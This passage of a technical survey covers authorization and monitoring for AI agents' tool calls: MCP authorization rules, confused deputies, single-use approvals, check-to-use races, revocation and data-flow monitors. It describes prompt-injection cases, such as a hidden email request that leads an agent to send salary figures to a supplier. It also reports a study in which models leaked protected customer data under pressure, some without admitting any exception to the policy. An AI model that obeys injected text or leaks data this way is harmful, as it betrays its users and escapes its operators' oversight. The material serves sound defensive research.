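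Check 5 prevents a signer from certifying a server for restricted data if the host trusts that signer only for internal data. Check 8 stops an attacker from copying a valid assertion to another address, but only if the assertion lists hosts. Metere added this check after adversarial tests exposed the weakness in an earlier version. The eight checks are strict only in the product's high-security edition. The open edition warns about a failure and lets the host decide whether to proceed.

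The host lets the model call only the tools on a closed list that it keeps for each admitted server. Gmail's list includes `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. If injected text causes the model to request `delete_everything`, the host refuses before sending anything over the network, even if the server advertises such a tool. The host also repeats the admission check at each call.

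Google does not publish a clearance assertion, so in the case that motivated the design, the host skips the eight checks and relies on a signed configuration that Enclawed supplies. The closed tool list provides most of the protection in that case. Such a list is also much easier to adopt than the assertion, which is useful only if server operators and hosts agree on its format.

Metere tested both parts with attacks that a language model generated. The host rejected all 27,025 distinct attempts to get past the tool list with altered names, and all 14,378 forged assertions. These counts are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the list accepts only exact matches, so any other string should fail, and the model had no trusted key to sign a forgery with. The tests are useful for finding programming mistakes, but they come from the vendor and cannot show that the list contains the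 right tools.

The assertion covers the server's identity and version but not its tool definitions, and the list contains only names, so an admitted server could rewrite the description of `create_draft` and still pass every check. Metere acknowledges that admission applies to a single moment and proposes a separate monitor that would keep a baseline for each pair of verified server and tool name. This amounts to pinning with a more reliable record of which server each pinned definition belongs to. Without that record, an impostor could supply the baseline.

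### The caller

For the caller, Liu's I4 requires that grants, handles and approvals work only for the principal they belong to. The best-known violation is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory, which also contained the billing records. A user without access to the billing file asked the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the records.

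A tool server can easily have the same problem as the compiler. Suppose a company's notes server holds one credential that opens every employee's notes, and employees reach the server through their agents. If the server checks only that its own credential works, anyone can read any note by asking for it.

The policy engine that Bhatt and colleagues add to ETDI needs care for the same reason. It receives the tool's identity as the principal, and the user's identity only as part of the context. A rule that lets a tool read annual reports would therefore let every user read them through that tool, unless the rule's author added a condition about the user. Liu's predicate prevents this omission by making the caller a required term.

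#### Owners and delegates

Letting people open only what they own stops strangers, but it also blocks people to whom the owner has given access. For example, if Mara owns a note and has given Jonas permission to read it, but not Petra, this rule blocks both Jonas and Petra.

| Rule the server applies | Mara | Jonas | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's own credential opens the note | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
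| The caller owns the note | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| The caller has a matching grant | Allowed, if she has one | Allowed | Refused |

The ownership rule refuses Jonas because it cannot represent Mara's permission. Jonas might borrow Mara's login instead, but that would give him all her authority and put her name on everything he did. A grant names Jonas, the note and the operation. Under Liu's predicate, the owner needs a grant too. This is useful when an agent acts for her, because the agent can then have access to one note without access to everything she owns.

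Liu measured both effects with the 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows used to test HCP. A configuration with ordinary connection controls, including an ownership check, completed 24 of the workflows and rejected one, a delegated read. When Liu removed the identity check, all 25 workflows succeeded, but successful attacks rose from 11 to 14. HCP, which matches grants to callers, had neither problem. The check also has to cover stored data. When Liu deleted the part of HCP that compares a handle's owner with the caller, two attacks succeeded.

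Jonas's agent may need to hand part of a task to another agent. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system whose tokens let each holder narrow the permissions before passing them on. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening the permissions, but the initial scope can still be wrong because a language model may help choose it.

Binding calls to the right principal does not stop prompt injection. Metere calls a model a "confused deputy" when hostile text steers it into calling a tool. The comparison is fair, since the agent has authority that the attacker lacks. But the runtime still identifies the caller correctly, because the agent is acting for the user and the person who wrote the hostile text is not a principal. I4 therefore holds, and the runtime can refuse the call only if the user's grant does not cover it.

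#### MCP's changing authorization rules

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. The revision of 26 March 2025 added an optional one for HTTP connections, based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets an application use access tokens to act for a user. In that design, the MCP server both issued tokens to clients and checked them.

The revision of 18 June 2025 moved the job of issuing tokens to an authorization server, which may be a company's existing login service, and left the MCP server to check them. To prevent one kind of confused deputy, the revision also says that clients must name the server they want a token for, and servers must reject tokens meant for another server. Otherwise a hostile server could take the token a user had sent it and present it to the company's notes server. For similar reasons, the revision forbids servers from passing a client's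 token to another service.

The 25 November 2025 revision made it easier to start with narrow permissions, because a server can ask for more scopes when a call needs them. Sessions ended in July 2026, so a server now has to identify the caller from the credential in each request.

These rules concern access to a server. A valid token for the right server does not show that Jonas may open Mara's note, so the server or the runtime still has to check whether he has been granted access to it.

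### The resource

For the remaining binding, I3 requires the runtime to check the object that the tool will touch, whatever the caller says it is. Suppose a request to `read_note` contains an identifier, which the tool uses to find the note, and a separate hint in which the caller names the resource. The caller has a grant for note A and names A in the hint, but the identifier identifies note B. A runtime that relies on the hint finds a matching grant and lets the tool open B. Under I3, the adapter determines that the tool will open B, and the runtime refuses because no grant covers B.

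Liu's tests of HCP include one with a conflicting hint from the caller. In one altered copy of the code, the caller's hint took precedence over the adapter's answer. The copy still completed all 25 legitimate workflows and stopped all 18 scripted attacks, none of which depended on a difference between the label and the object. Only the separate test with the conflicting hint revealed the fault, by producing an unauthorized read.

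A tester should test the conflict in both directions. If the hint names a note outside the grant but the identifier leads to a note inside it, the call should go ahead. A refusal would be safe, but it would show that the hint still affects the decision. MCP's rule for mismatched HTTP headers is stricter, because a gateway may already have acted on the header.

#### Finding the real object

A runtime resolves a label by following the same rules as the system that will act on it. The path `reports/../private/plan.txt` starts in `reports` but leads to a file in `private`. An email address may belong to a mailing list with fifty members. A runtime can also wrongly treat different labels as the same. Many systems ignore capitalization in names, but Liu found that a check that ignored it in identity fields could admit a different recipient from the one in the grant.

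Someone has to give the runtime this knowledge. HCP relies on each tool's adapter for it. Zhou and Zhang describe AC4A, which uses functions supplied by the application's developer to work out what permissions an API call needs, and ceLLMate, which links an action such as a purchase to the web requests that carry it out. If one of these mappings is wrong, the runtime can apply its rule correctly to the wrong object. Another system, ZTAC, resolves the object before the decision and checks it again when it is used, in case it has changed.

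For a remote tool, the label alone may not be enough to identify the resource. A gateway can see the label `note-17` in a request, but the server's database determines which note that is. Liu's gateway comparator, a second implementation of the eight invariants, therefore identifies the caller at the gateway and resolves the resource in the service behind it. This is possible only if the operator controls the service. An operator using somebody else's server has to trust that it will open the resource its labels suggest.

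#### Restrictions lost in translation

Even if every component identifies its object correctly, a restriction can be lost between components. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly in a structured policy, but then issues a mail service credential that contains only a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and will deliver the summary to Bob, because the credential doesn't restrict the recipient.

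They state the requirement that the system has broken as a condition on sets:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it allows, written in the policy's own terms. M(P) stands for the credentials and checks that implement the policy, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects they would allow in practice, such as a request to the mail service with certain addresses and text. The function α translates each of these practical effects into the policy's terms. The condition requires that the policy permit everything the implementation allows.

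In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains one effect, (send, summary, Alice). The general credential also allows a request that α translates as (send, summary, Bob). That effect is outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. Because the condition covers what the agent could do, a series of well-behaved runs cannot show that it holds.

A deployment can restore the limit by having the mail service check the recipient, or by having the runtime check it before the request reaches the service. The runtime check works only if the agent has no other way to use the credential. Verifying the credential more carefully would not help, because the credential never contained the limit.

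The condition also describes the problem with the conflicting hint more exactly. The practical effect is opening note B, which α should translate as (read, B). If α uses the caller's hint, it instead produces (read, A), which is in ⟦P⟧, so the condition appears to hold even though the agent has read the wrong note. Any proof that a system preserves its policy therefore depends on resolving resources correctly.

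For a program to check the condition automatically, Zhou and Zhang require the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects to use a sufficiently simple logical language, and the system to block side channels that bypass the checks. Where it is unclear which object an argument will reach, α must include every object it might reach, which will sometimes block legitimate calls. For limits that build up over time, such as one purchase per task, the sets must contain whole histories, because two purchases can each look acceptable separately.

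The condition is deliberately one-sided. An implementation that refuses everything satisfies it, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The condition also gives no protection if the policy is wrong. If the user meant Alice in accounts but the policy names Alice in sales, an implementation that follows the policy will send the summary to the wrong person.

#### Effect contracts

To apply the condition, the runtime needs to know what each tool can do, but an MCP definition need not mention that the tool keeps a copy of its input or sends it to another company. Zhou and Zhang propose adding an effect contract, which would list the resources an operation may access, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make elsewhere. The runtime could then compare the contract with the policy before allowing a call.

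The runtime may block useful work if a contract lists an effect that the tool can't produce, and may allow something nobody authorized if the contract omits an effect that the tool can produce. A contract also goes out of date when the tool's behaviour changes. The wallpaper tool's contract would be accurate on the day of approval and false a few weeks later, even though the tool's name and arguments stayed the same.

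Zhou and Zhang suggest building contracts from several kinds of evidence. Program analysis can find operations the code might perform, records of past runs can show what it did, and the developer can describe what happens inside a remote service. Operators could also run the tool in an isolated environment, watch where data goes, and compare the results across versions. Reviewers would then decide whether existing grants cover any new recipient or side effect.

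This is a research direction, not a working system, but it addresses what a tool does, which pinned and signed definitions do not. It would probably work best for software that runs on the organisation's own machines. In the wallpaper case, a monitor could record the tool opening the documents folder and uploading files. Monitoring would have to continue in ordinary use, because a hostile tool might behave well when it detects a test environment.

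If a tool runs on someone else's server, the deployment can observe what it sends but not what the server does afterwards. A cautious contract would therefore list the server's operator as a recipient of every argument and assume that the operator may keep or share it. Permission to call the tool is then also permission to disclose its arguments to the operator, so whoever writes the grant should decide whether the operator may receive that data.

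## Approvals, expiry and revocation

A grant or approval records a past decision, and the facts may have changed by the time the call runs. Zhou and Zhang describe three changes that leave a credential valid although the action is no longer authorized. Another agent may have spent the whole amount allowed for the task, an earlier attempt at the same action may have succeeded, or somebody may have revoked the grant. The credential's signature is still correct in all three cases, so the runtime also needs a record of what has happened since the credential was issued.

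### An approval for one action

Under invariant I8, an approval is valid only once and only for the request it answered. Suppose an agent proposes to delete three draft files and the user clicks "yes". That click should let this caller delete those three files, once, within the next few minutes. If the runtime stores only that the user approved `delete_files`, the agent can use the same approval to delete other files the next day.

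The July 2026 revision of MCP changed how a server obtains such a confirmation. Previously, the server could send the client a question while the original call stayed open. Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that this worked poorly for large deployments, because the machine that asked had to stay available, or share its state with others, until the user answered. Under the new pattern, defined in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server ends the call by requesting more input, and the client repeats the call with the answer. The server can put whatever it needs to resume into an opaque string called `requestState`, which the client keeps and sends back.

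Liu built the approval step of HCP on this pattern. For the three draft files, it works as follows:

1. The client sends a `tools/call` request for `delete_files` with the three file names.
2. HCP confirms that the client can display forms, then returns a yes-or-no question and a state string. The string contains the principal, the capability, a digest (a hash of the request), an identifier for the question, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number that works only once. A cryptographic code protects these fields against alteration.
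3. The client puts the question to the user. It then repeats the call under a new request number, with the answer and the unchanged string.
4. HCP verifies the code and compares the fields with the repeated request. If the answer is missing, HCP asks again without using up the nonce. A malformed answer produces an error.
5. Once it has a valid answer, HCP marks the nonce as used. Only an explicit "true" lets the call continue.
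6. HCP checks the current grants again before it runs the tool. If an administrator revoked the grant while the dialog was open, the files stay where they are.

HCP marks the nonce as used before deleting the files, because otherwise two copies of the same approved request could arrive together and both pass. If HCP crashes between the two steps, the approval is lost and the user has to confirm again, but that is better than accepting the same approval twice. A "no" also uses up the nonce, so a client cannot resend the same string with the answer changed to "yes".

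### Required and recommended protections

Clients must return the state string unchanged and must not inspect it. A malicious client can ignore both rules, so the Model Context Protocol also requires servers to treat the returned string as attacker-controlled input. However, several of the fields that HCP checks are only recommended.

| Protection | Status in MCP | Misuse possible without it |
|---|---|---|
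| Integrity code | Required if the state influences authorization, resource access or business logic | The client changes the file names or skips the confirmation step |
| Principal | Recommended | Another user presents a string copied from a log |
| Capability and request digest | Recommended, as an identifier for the original request | A "yes" to deleting drafts accompanies a call that deletes contracts |
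| Question identifier | Not among the recommended contents of the string | A "yes" to one question counts as the answer to another |
| Expiry | Recommended | Last month's approval still works after the files have changed |
| One-time use | Required on the server where an operation must happen at most once; the method is open | The client resends an approved payment and the money goes out twice |

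In Körbächer's example of the first misuse, the server's string records that the operation is at step 1 and concerns files a, b and c. The client returns a string with step 2 and the file `/etc/passwd`, and the server resumes as if the user had already consented. Encoding the string in base64, a common way to write data as plain characters, doesn't protect it because anyone can decode, edit and re-encode it. A server may leave out the integrity code only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request.

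A server can therefore follow every "must" and still accept one user's approval when another user submits it. The integrity code shows that the server issued the string, but if the string doesn't name a principal, the server has nothing to compare with the caller. When Liu deleted HCP's checks one at a time, removing either the principal check or the single-use check let one of the 18 scripted attacks succeed. All 18 still failed without the integrity, request or expiry check, and only a separate test of the missing check exposed the fault.

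MCP suggests that the digest cover the method name and the request's "salient parameters", which leaves the developer to decide which parameters matter. If a payment's digest covers the amount but not the recipient, an approval to pay one supplier will also work for paying another the same amount. If the digest covers a label such as `note-17`, the label might refer to a different note by the time the user answers, so the runtime has to resolve it again on the second call.

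One-time use is the hardest protection to provide, because a nonce prevents reuse only if the server records which nonces it has accepted. Model Context Protocol states that the principal, digest and expiry "do not by themselves guarantee single-use". A service that runs on several machines needs a shared record, or a client can send the same nonce to two machines and have both accept it. HCP keeps its record in the memory of one process, so Liu claims at-most-once execution only within that process. For operations that need one-time use, the server has to give up part of the statelessness that motivated the new pattern, although Körbächer notes that an operation like a repeated read can often do without the record.

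### What a valid approval leaves unproven

These checks show that the runtime issued the string for this request and that a client returned "true" in time, but not that a person read the question. The server creates the string before anyone answers, so the integrity code covers the request but not the reply. A compromised host could fill in "true" without displaying anything. Liu rules this out by assuming a trustworthy host, and states that a valid code does not show that a human reviewed or intended the action.

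Even with an honest host, users may not know what they are approving. The server writes the question, which in Körbächer's example is "Delete 3 files?", so the user can't tell from it which files would be deleted. The digest ties the approval to the arguments, but the protocol doesn't ensure that the displayed text matches those arguments. A runtime could reduce this problem by composing the dialog itself from the arguments and the resolved resources.

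MCP also lets a server ask again any number of times, so a hostile server can wear the user down. Körbächer recommends keeping a count of the rounds in the protected state and refusing the operation after a set number.

### Changes between the check and the action

A careful approval can also go out of date. In a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as if it still held. In a classic file-system example, a privileged program checks that a user may write to `report.txt` and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces `report.txt` with a link to the password file, so the program overwrites the password file instead.

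Ordinary programs leave an attacker very little time between checking something and acting on it. An agent leaves much more, because the model has to read the result of one call before it proposes the next. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined the correct sequence of calls for the 66 AgentDojo tasks that involve at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged.

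They tested three defences:

- Prompt rewriting has a model rephrase the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring has GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and label pairs of tools that could form a check and a use. The monitor then halts any sequence that contains such a pair. It detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, and 14 per cent of those in the agent's own plans.
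- Tool fusing combines a labeled pair into one tool that runs both steps together. In the Slack tasks, it shortened the average gap between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12 to 8 per cent, and the gap shrank from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. With 66 tasks, that is a drop of about three runs. The starting figure of 12 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the hand labeling, which found 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable, and Lilienthal and Hong do not explain the difference. The labels mark places where a change could do harm, and the study did not include an attacker who tried to exploit them.

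The shorter gap is the more convincing result, but fusing has a drawback that these figures don't measure. Fusing two tools saves time because the model no longer interprets the first result before the second call. If that interpretation was the check, as when the model reads an invoice and decides whether to pay it, fusing removes it. Fusing is therefore safe only when ordinary code can test the condition.

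#### Browser agents

Web pages change constantly, so browser agents have the same problem in a more visible form. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. They define the flaw in terms of the page's state when the agent looked, s_c, and its state when the action took effect, s_u:

s_c ≠ s_u ∧ Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

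Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The condition therefore requires that the page changed and that the change gave the same action a different target or meaning. For example, an advertisement meets the condition if it moves to the spot where the agent clicks, but not if it loads elsewhere on the page.

All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and most failed on every kind. Agents that select page elements by their identity often coped with moving buttons, whereas agents that click at screen coordinates did not. Selecting the right element did not help when its meaning changed. In one test, the agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. It sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks, so it presses the correct button and exceeds the limit.

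Jiang and colleagues propose a monitor that records changes to the page while the model is processing. Just before the action, the monitor checks the record. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but cannot eliminate it, because a browser offers no way to freeze a page. The monitor also doesn't check whether a change matters to the task, so a busy page may cause many needless cancellations.

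Operating systems avoid the race by combining the check and the use in one operation. For the ticket, the order would include the highest acceptable price, and the shop would compare it with the current price as it accepts the order. This requires the shop's cooperation. A runtime that controls only the agent's side can at best check the price just before it sends the order.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. The flaw, CVE-2025-59536, affected versions before 1.0.111 and has a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The paper compares it to a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, in which the result of a check goes stale before the system acts on it. The comparison is loose, since Claude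 Code ran the code before the check, but in both cases the system fails to keep the decision and the action in the right order.

### Revocation when a subtask ends

An expiry time limits how long a permission lasts, but whoever sets it has to guess how long the work will take. A limit that is too short interrupts the agent, and one that is too long leaves it with a permission it no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) instead ties the end of a permission to an event. Its system, PORTICO, gives a coding agent temporary permissions and withdraws each one when the subtask that needed it is finished.

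PORTICO starts from a written contract for the task. The contract lists the resources available at the start, further resources the agent may request, the events that end each temporary permission, and actions that are always forbidden. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

1. At the start, the agent can use only the API file, its test file and the test command.
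2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. The contract has no rule for this file, so PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent requests access to the serialization file. A rule in the contract covers the request, and PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing the file, which become available on the next turn.
4. The agent uses the handles to edit the file.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO revokes the handles. They disappear from the agent's list of options.
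6. The agent presents an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses because the permission has closed.

The model's request in step 3 can only select a rule that the contract's author wrote in advance. In step 5, a test result closes the permission only if PORTICO itself launched the tests, and a statement by the model that the subtask is complete has no effect. Without this restriction, injected text could keep a permission open or reopen it. PORTICO renews a closed permission only after a fresh event from a trusted source, such as a new phase of the task or a human approval.

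To measure the effect of revocation alone, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. The two performed equally well up to the end of each subtask. After that, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the copy allowed all ten. In a separate scripted test, PORTICO executed none of six forbidden writes and the copy executed all six. Six runs with live models, covering file writes, version control changes and network access, showed the same difference.

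These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system without revocation will honour old permissions. They are good evidence that the implementation works, but they don't measure how often a real agent would misuse a leftover permission. Hiding actions the agent cannot use also seems to reduce blocked proposals. Under the same rules, there were 67 across four tasks when those actions were hidden and 84 when the agent could see every possible action. No forbidden action ran in either condition.

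PORTICO depends on its contract, and a rule that allows too much will keep doing so while the permission is open. It also needs a reliable way to work out what each shell command would do. If it cannot classify a command, it refuses it or requires explicit approval.

#### What revocation can no longer stop

Revocation can itself have a TOCTOU flaw. Suppose PORTICO allows a write, but the closing event (the tests passing) happens before the write reaches the disk. The experiments avoided this by handling one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system with concurrent requests must either put the closing event and the write in a definite order or check the handle again immediately before the write. Otherwise, revocation stops new requests, but calls already allowed still take effect.

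The further an action has progressed, the less revocation can achieve. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access to a data source prevents future reads but leaves the agent with what it has already read. After an agent has submitted a request to another service, only that service can cancel it, and nobody can recall a message that a recipient has already received.

Delegation complicates revocation because two people may each have authorized the same agent. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, treats each delegation as a link in a graph. When someone removes a link, the agent keeps its access as long as an independent chain of authorization still reaches it.

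### One purchase, two buyers

Agents that share a limit can exceed it together even when each grant is checked correctly. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a task that allows the purchase of one item. The main agent delegates to two buying agents and gives each a grant to buy one item. Both grants are genuine and current, and each agent stays within its own, but together they can buy two items.

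Having each agent check the purchase record first does not help much. If A and B both check before either has bought anything, both see that one item remains. This is another TOCTOU flaw, and it can occur without an attacker.

#### Reserving before buying

The remedy is to reserve part of the limit before placing an order. The runtime allows a new reservation only if

completed + reserved < limit

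and it performs this comparison and adds the reservation as one indivisible step. With a limit of one, A's request finds 0 + 0 < 1 and takes the reservation. B's request then finds 0 + 1 < 1, which is false, and the runtime refuses it. The result is the same however close together the requests arrive, provided that both use the same record.

Now suppose A places its order and the connection times out. The shop may or may not have received the order. If the runtime assumes failure and releases the reservation, B can buy a second item. If it lets A repeat the order as a new request, A may buy the second item itself.

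The runtime can make the retry safer by attaching the same operation identifier to the first order and every repetition of it. A shop that supports duplicate detection then won't process the order twice. The shop may still not report whether the first order succeeded, so the runtime should keep the reservation until the shop or another record confirms the outcome. Revoking A's grant at this stage prevents a retry but doesn't establish whether the item is on its way.

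#### When the agent makes a new plan

Databases and payment systems have used both techniques for decades, but they assume that a retry repeats the original request. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent that receives a timeout might instead change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool. If A gives up on the first shop and orders from a second one, the second shop has no record of e and no reason to reject the order.

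The reservation can still block a second purchase even though the new plan gets past the identifier. If the runtime still counts the first order as possibly complete, the limit leaves no room for another purchase, whichever shop A chooses. This works only if the runtime recognises the new action as a purchase under the same task. It would probably recognise a call to a second shop's `buy_item` tool, but an email asking a supplier to send the item is much harder to classify.

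Asking the user for approval might not prevent the duplicate either. The order to the second shop has a different digest, so the runtime would correctly require a new approval. The user would then see an ordinary request to buy one item and might well approve it, unless the dialog mentioned the earlier order, whose outcome is unknown.

If the first order failed and the shop never answers, holding the reservation leaves the user without the item until somebody investigates. Many systems handle mistakes such as a duplicate order by reversing them afterwards, and the user can often return the second item. A disclosure can't be reversed, so a runtime has more reason to wait when the uncertain action was a message.

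### Rules over the execution history

A purchase limit is a rule that depends on earlier events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a general system for enforcing such rules. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph and links events where one may have influenced another. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against the policy, using the caller's verified identity and the events that led up to the action.

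Policies are written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules for which evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer. This rule requires approval for protected calls:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The rule denies a protected call if the facts do not include an approval for it. Other rules can allow actions, but a denial takes precedence. If no rule matches, the deployment's default applies. Rules can follow chains of influence of any length, so a policy can block an email that was influenced by an outside document several steps earlier.

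The approval rule's precision depends on how `HasApproval` is defined. If any approval in the session satisfies it, approval to delete drafts could also permit a payment. To enforce I8, the policy's author would have to compare the approval's caller, arguments and expiry with the current call, and record when an approval has been used.

Policies that take history into account can enforce fairly detailed business rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a benchmark of customer service tasks, with agents that already had the company's policy in their instructions. One rule stops an agent from booking checked bags for a customer who did not ask for any. Across three models, enforcement raised the average success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. This may be because a blocked agent receives an explanation and can correct its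 mistake.

On AgentDojo, 14.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against a prompting defence that repeats the user's request. Adding a FORGE policy that tracks the origin of data reduced this to 0.9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. Under a stricter policy based on information-flow control, the agents completed only 33.2 per cent of legitimate tasks.

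FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and the facts it records are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy expresses what its author intended. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct, so somebody has to check it.

The shared purchase exposes a limit of rules that look only at causal history. An author might try to forbid a second purchase like this:

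`Deny(a) :- Purchase(a), DependsOn(a, b), Purchase(b).`

This rule catches an agent that buys an item, reads the confirmation and then buys another. It would miss A and B, because neither purchase influenced the other and so the graph doesn't link them. FORGE waits until its record of the events behind an action is complete, but B's purchase is not among the events behind A's. FORGE rules can also use outside data, so a policy could check a shared count of purchases, but the service that keeps the count would still have to check and reserve in one step.

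## Where data may go after it has been read

An agent may have permission to read a secret and to write to a destination without having permission to copy the secret there. Suppose an office agent has separate permissions to read a salary file, so that it can answer the finance director's questions, and to message a supplier, so that it can arrange deliveries. An email from the supplier contains a hidden request for the salary figures. The model reads the file and proposes a message to the supplier that includes the figures.

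The grant predicate allows both the `read_file` call on the salary file and the `send_message` call to the supplier's address, because a current grant covers each. The predicate has no term for what a message contains or where the content came from, so it gives the same result for this message as for one about Friday's delivery. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to send it.

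A runtime cannot always decide whether to allow a call by examining that call alone. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents' shell commands, gives an example. A user lets an agent upload a status report to an outside site but wants a server inventory to stay inside the company. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. A monitor should allow the first upload and deny the second, so it has to keep a record of what the agent did between them.

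The simplest way to control where data goes after it has been read is to track the order of events. In a case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent reads database records and then updates a project item on GitHub. The task permits both actions, but a separate rule denies the update because it follows a sensitive read and nobody has declared an exception. This rule is easy to enforce, but as described it ignores the update's content, so it would also block an update unrelated to the records.

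### Disclosure through ordinary arguments

Often the task has already put the protected data in the model's context, so the agent doesn't need to fetch it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models copy such data into an otherwise correct call. Each session gave the model an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to draft the context for a neutral product offer. The benchmark's policy prohibited using any of the four values for this purpose. In most sessions, the attacker claimed in a memo that the fields were mandatory, for example because the product could not launch without them.

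They define a disclosure as unauthorized if the datum is in the model's context, the model puts it into a field of the call, and the function allow(source, datum, purpose, destination, field) returns false. Of these five arguments, Liu's grant predicate contains only the destination, which appears there as the resource.

The study covered five models, with six levels of pressure and four versions of the privacy instruction, for 120 sessions in all.

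| What the model was told about the four values | Sessions that disclosed at least one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Keep personal data to a minimum | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Do not send these fields without authorization | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Not for this purpose or destination, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 (27%) |

Firmer instructions reduced disclosure, but the effect varied by model. Under the strictest wording, two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing in 12 sessions, while three Claude models did so in 8 of 18. When a model disclosed anything, it usually disclosed most of the profile, 3.25 of the four values on average. The DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions and never described an exception to the policy, so a monitor that checked their prose for such an admission would have missed every leak.

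These rates are rough because each combination of model, pressure and instruction had only one task and one session. The published results also don't isolate the effect of the pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks safest, with disclosures in 5 of 24 sessions, but the scorer could recover arguments from only 14 of its responses. The rate among those 14 is 36 per cent. The experiment stopped at the proposed call, so nothing left the test machine.

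#### A monitor that searches the arguments

Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that inspects each call before it runs:

1. Whoever deploys the agent registers each tool's destination and permitted argument fields, and attaches the source and permitted uses to each protected value.
2. The model proposes a call, and the monitor searches every argument for protected values. It also looks for canaries, which are marker strings that reveal copying, and for the outputs of registered conversions.
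3. For each match, it checks the purpose, destination and field against the permitted uses.
4. It blocks the call if any match fails. Other settings can remove or transform the value, or ask the user to confirm the exact call.

The registered conversions let the monitor block some indirect disclosures. For example, a fixed rule might convert an income of $175,000 to the tier "premium", which only financing may use. The monitor would then block a marketing call that contains "premium", even if the call doesn't include the income.

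The evidence for the monitor is slight. Dong and colleagues replayed 24 calls based on 12 existing sessions, and the monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed the three authorized ones. This confirms that the matching code works on calls written to exercise it. The main study ran without the monitor, and the paper lists eight rival defences for comparison but reports no results for them.

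A search for known values also misses paraphrases, such as "early thirties" for an age of 32. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, argues more broadly that an output filter may catch some sensitive values but cannot establish whether a summary was derived in an allowed way. Dong and colleagues looked for one indirect effect, in which a customer's income changes the product tier without appearing in the call. They found none in 60 calls by the two DeepSeek models, though both models used income to set the tier when the policy permitted it.

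### Labels checked at a pipe

The runtime doesn't have to recognise data in the model's output if it moves the data itself. Invariant I6 governs such transfers. In HCP, sending the salary file from one tool to another would work like this:

1. HCP stores the file's contents in a vault and gives the model a handle. The vault records the owner, the handle's lifetime and a label, such as "personal data".
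2. The model proposes to pipe the handle to a target tool.
3. HCP checks that the handle belongs to the caller and is still live.
4. It checks that a grant covers the destination.
5. It compares the label with the kinds of data that the target accepts, according to a declaration the operator trusts.
6. If every check passes, HCP gives the contents to the target without showing them to the model.

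Liu tested the label check by changing only the target's declaration and keeping the caller, source, target and contents the same. In both HCP and the gateway comparator, the write succeeded when the declaration allowed personal data and failed when it did not. When Liu removed the label check from HCP, one of the 18 scripted attacks succeeded.

The remedy works only if the data travels through the pipe. By default, a caller who may read the file can also ask HCP for its full text, and the model can then paste that text into an ordinary argument. The pasted text has no label, because the label is attached to the handle. In Liu's test, text sent this way reached a target where the same text would have been blocked if it had come from a pipe. Only removing the grant for the target stopped the transfer.

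### Sealed reads

A sealed read closes that gap. The adapter marks the file as pipe-only, so a read returns a handle instead of the text, and HCP does not show the contents even to a caller with a read grant. The model can still put the handle into a message, but the recipient gets only a meaningless reference.

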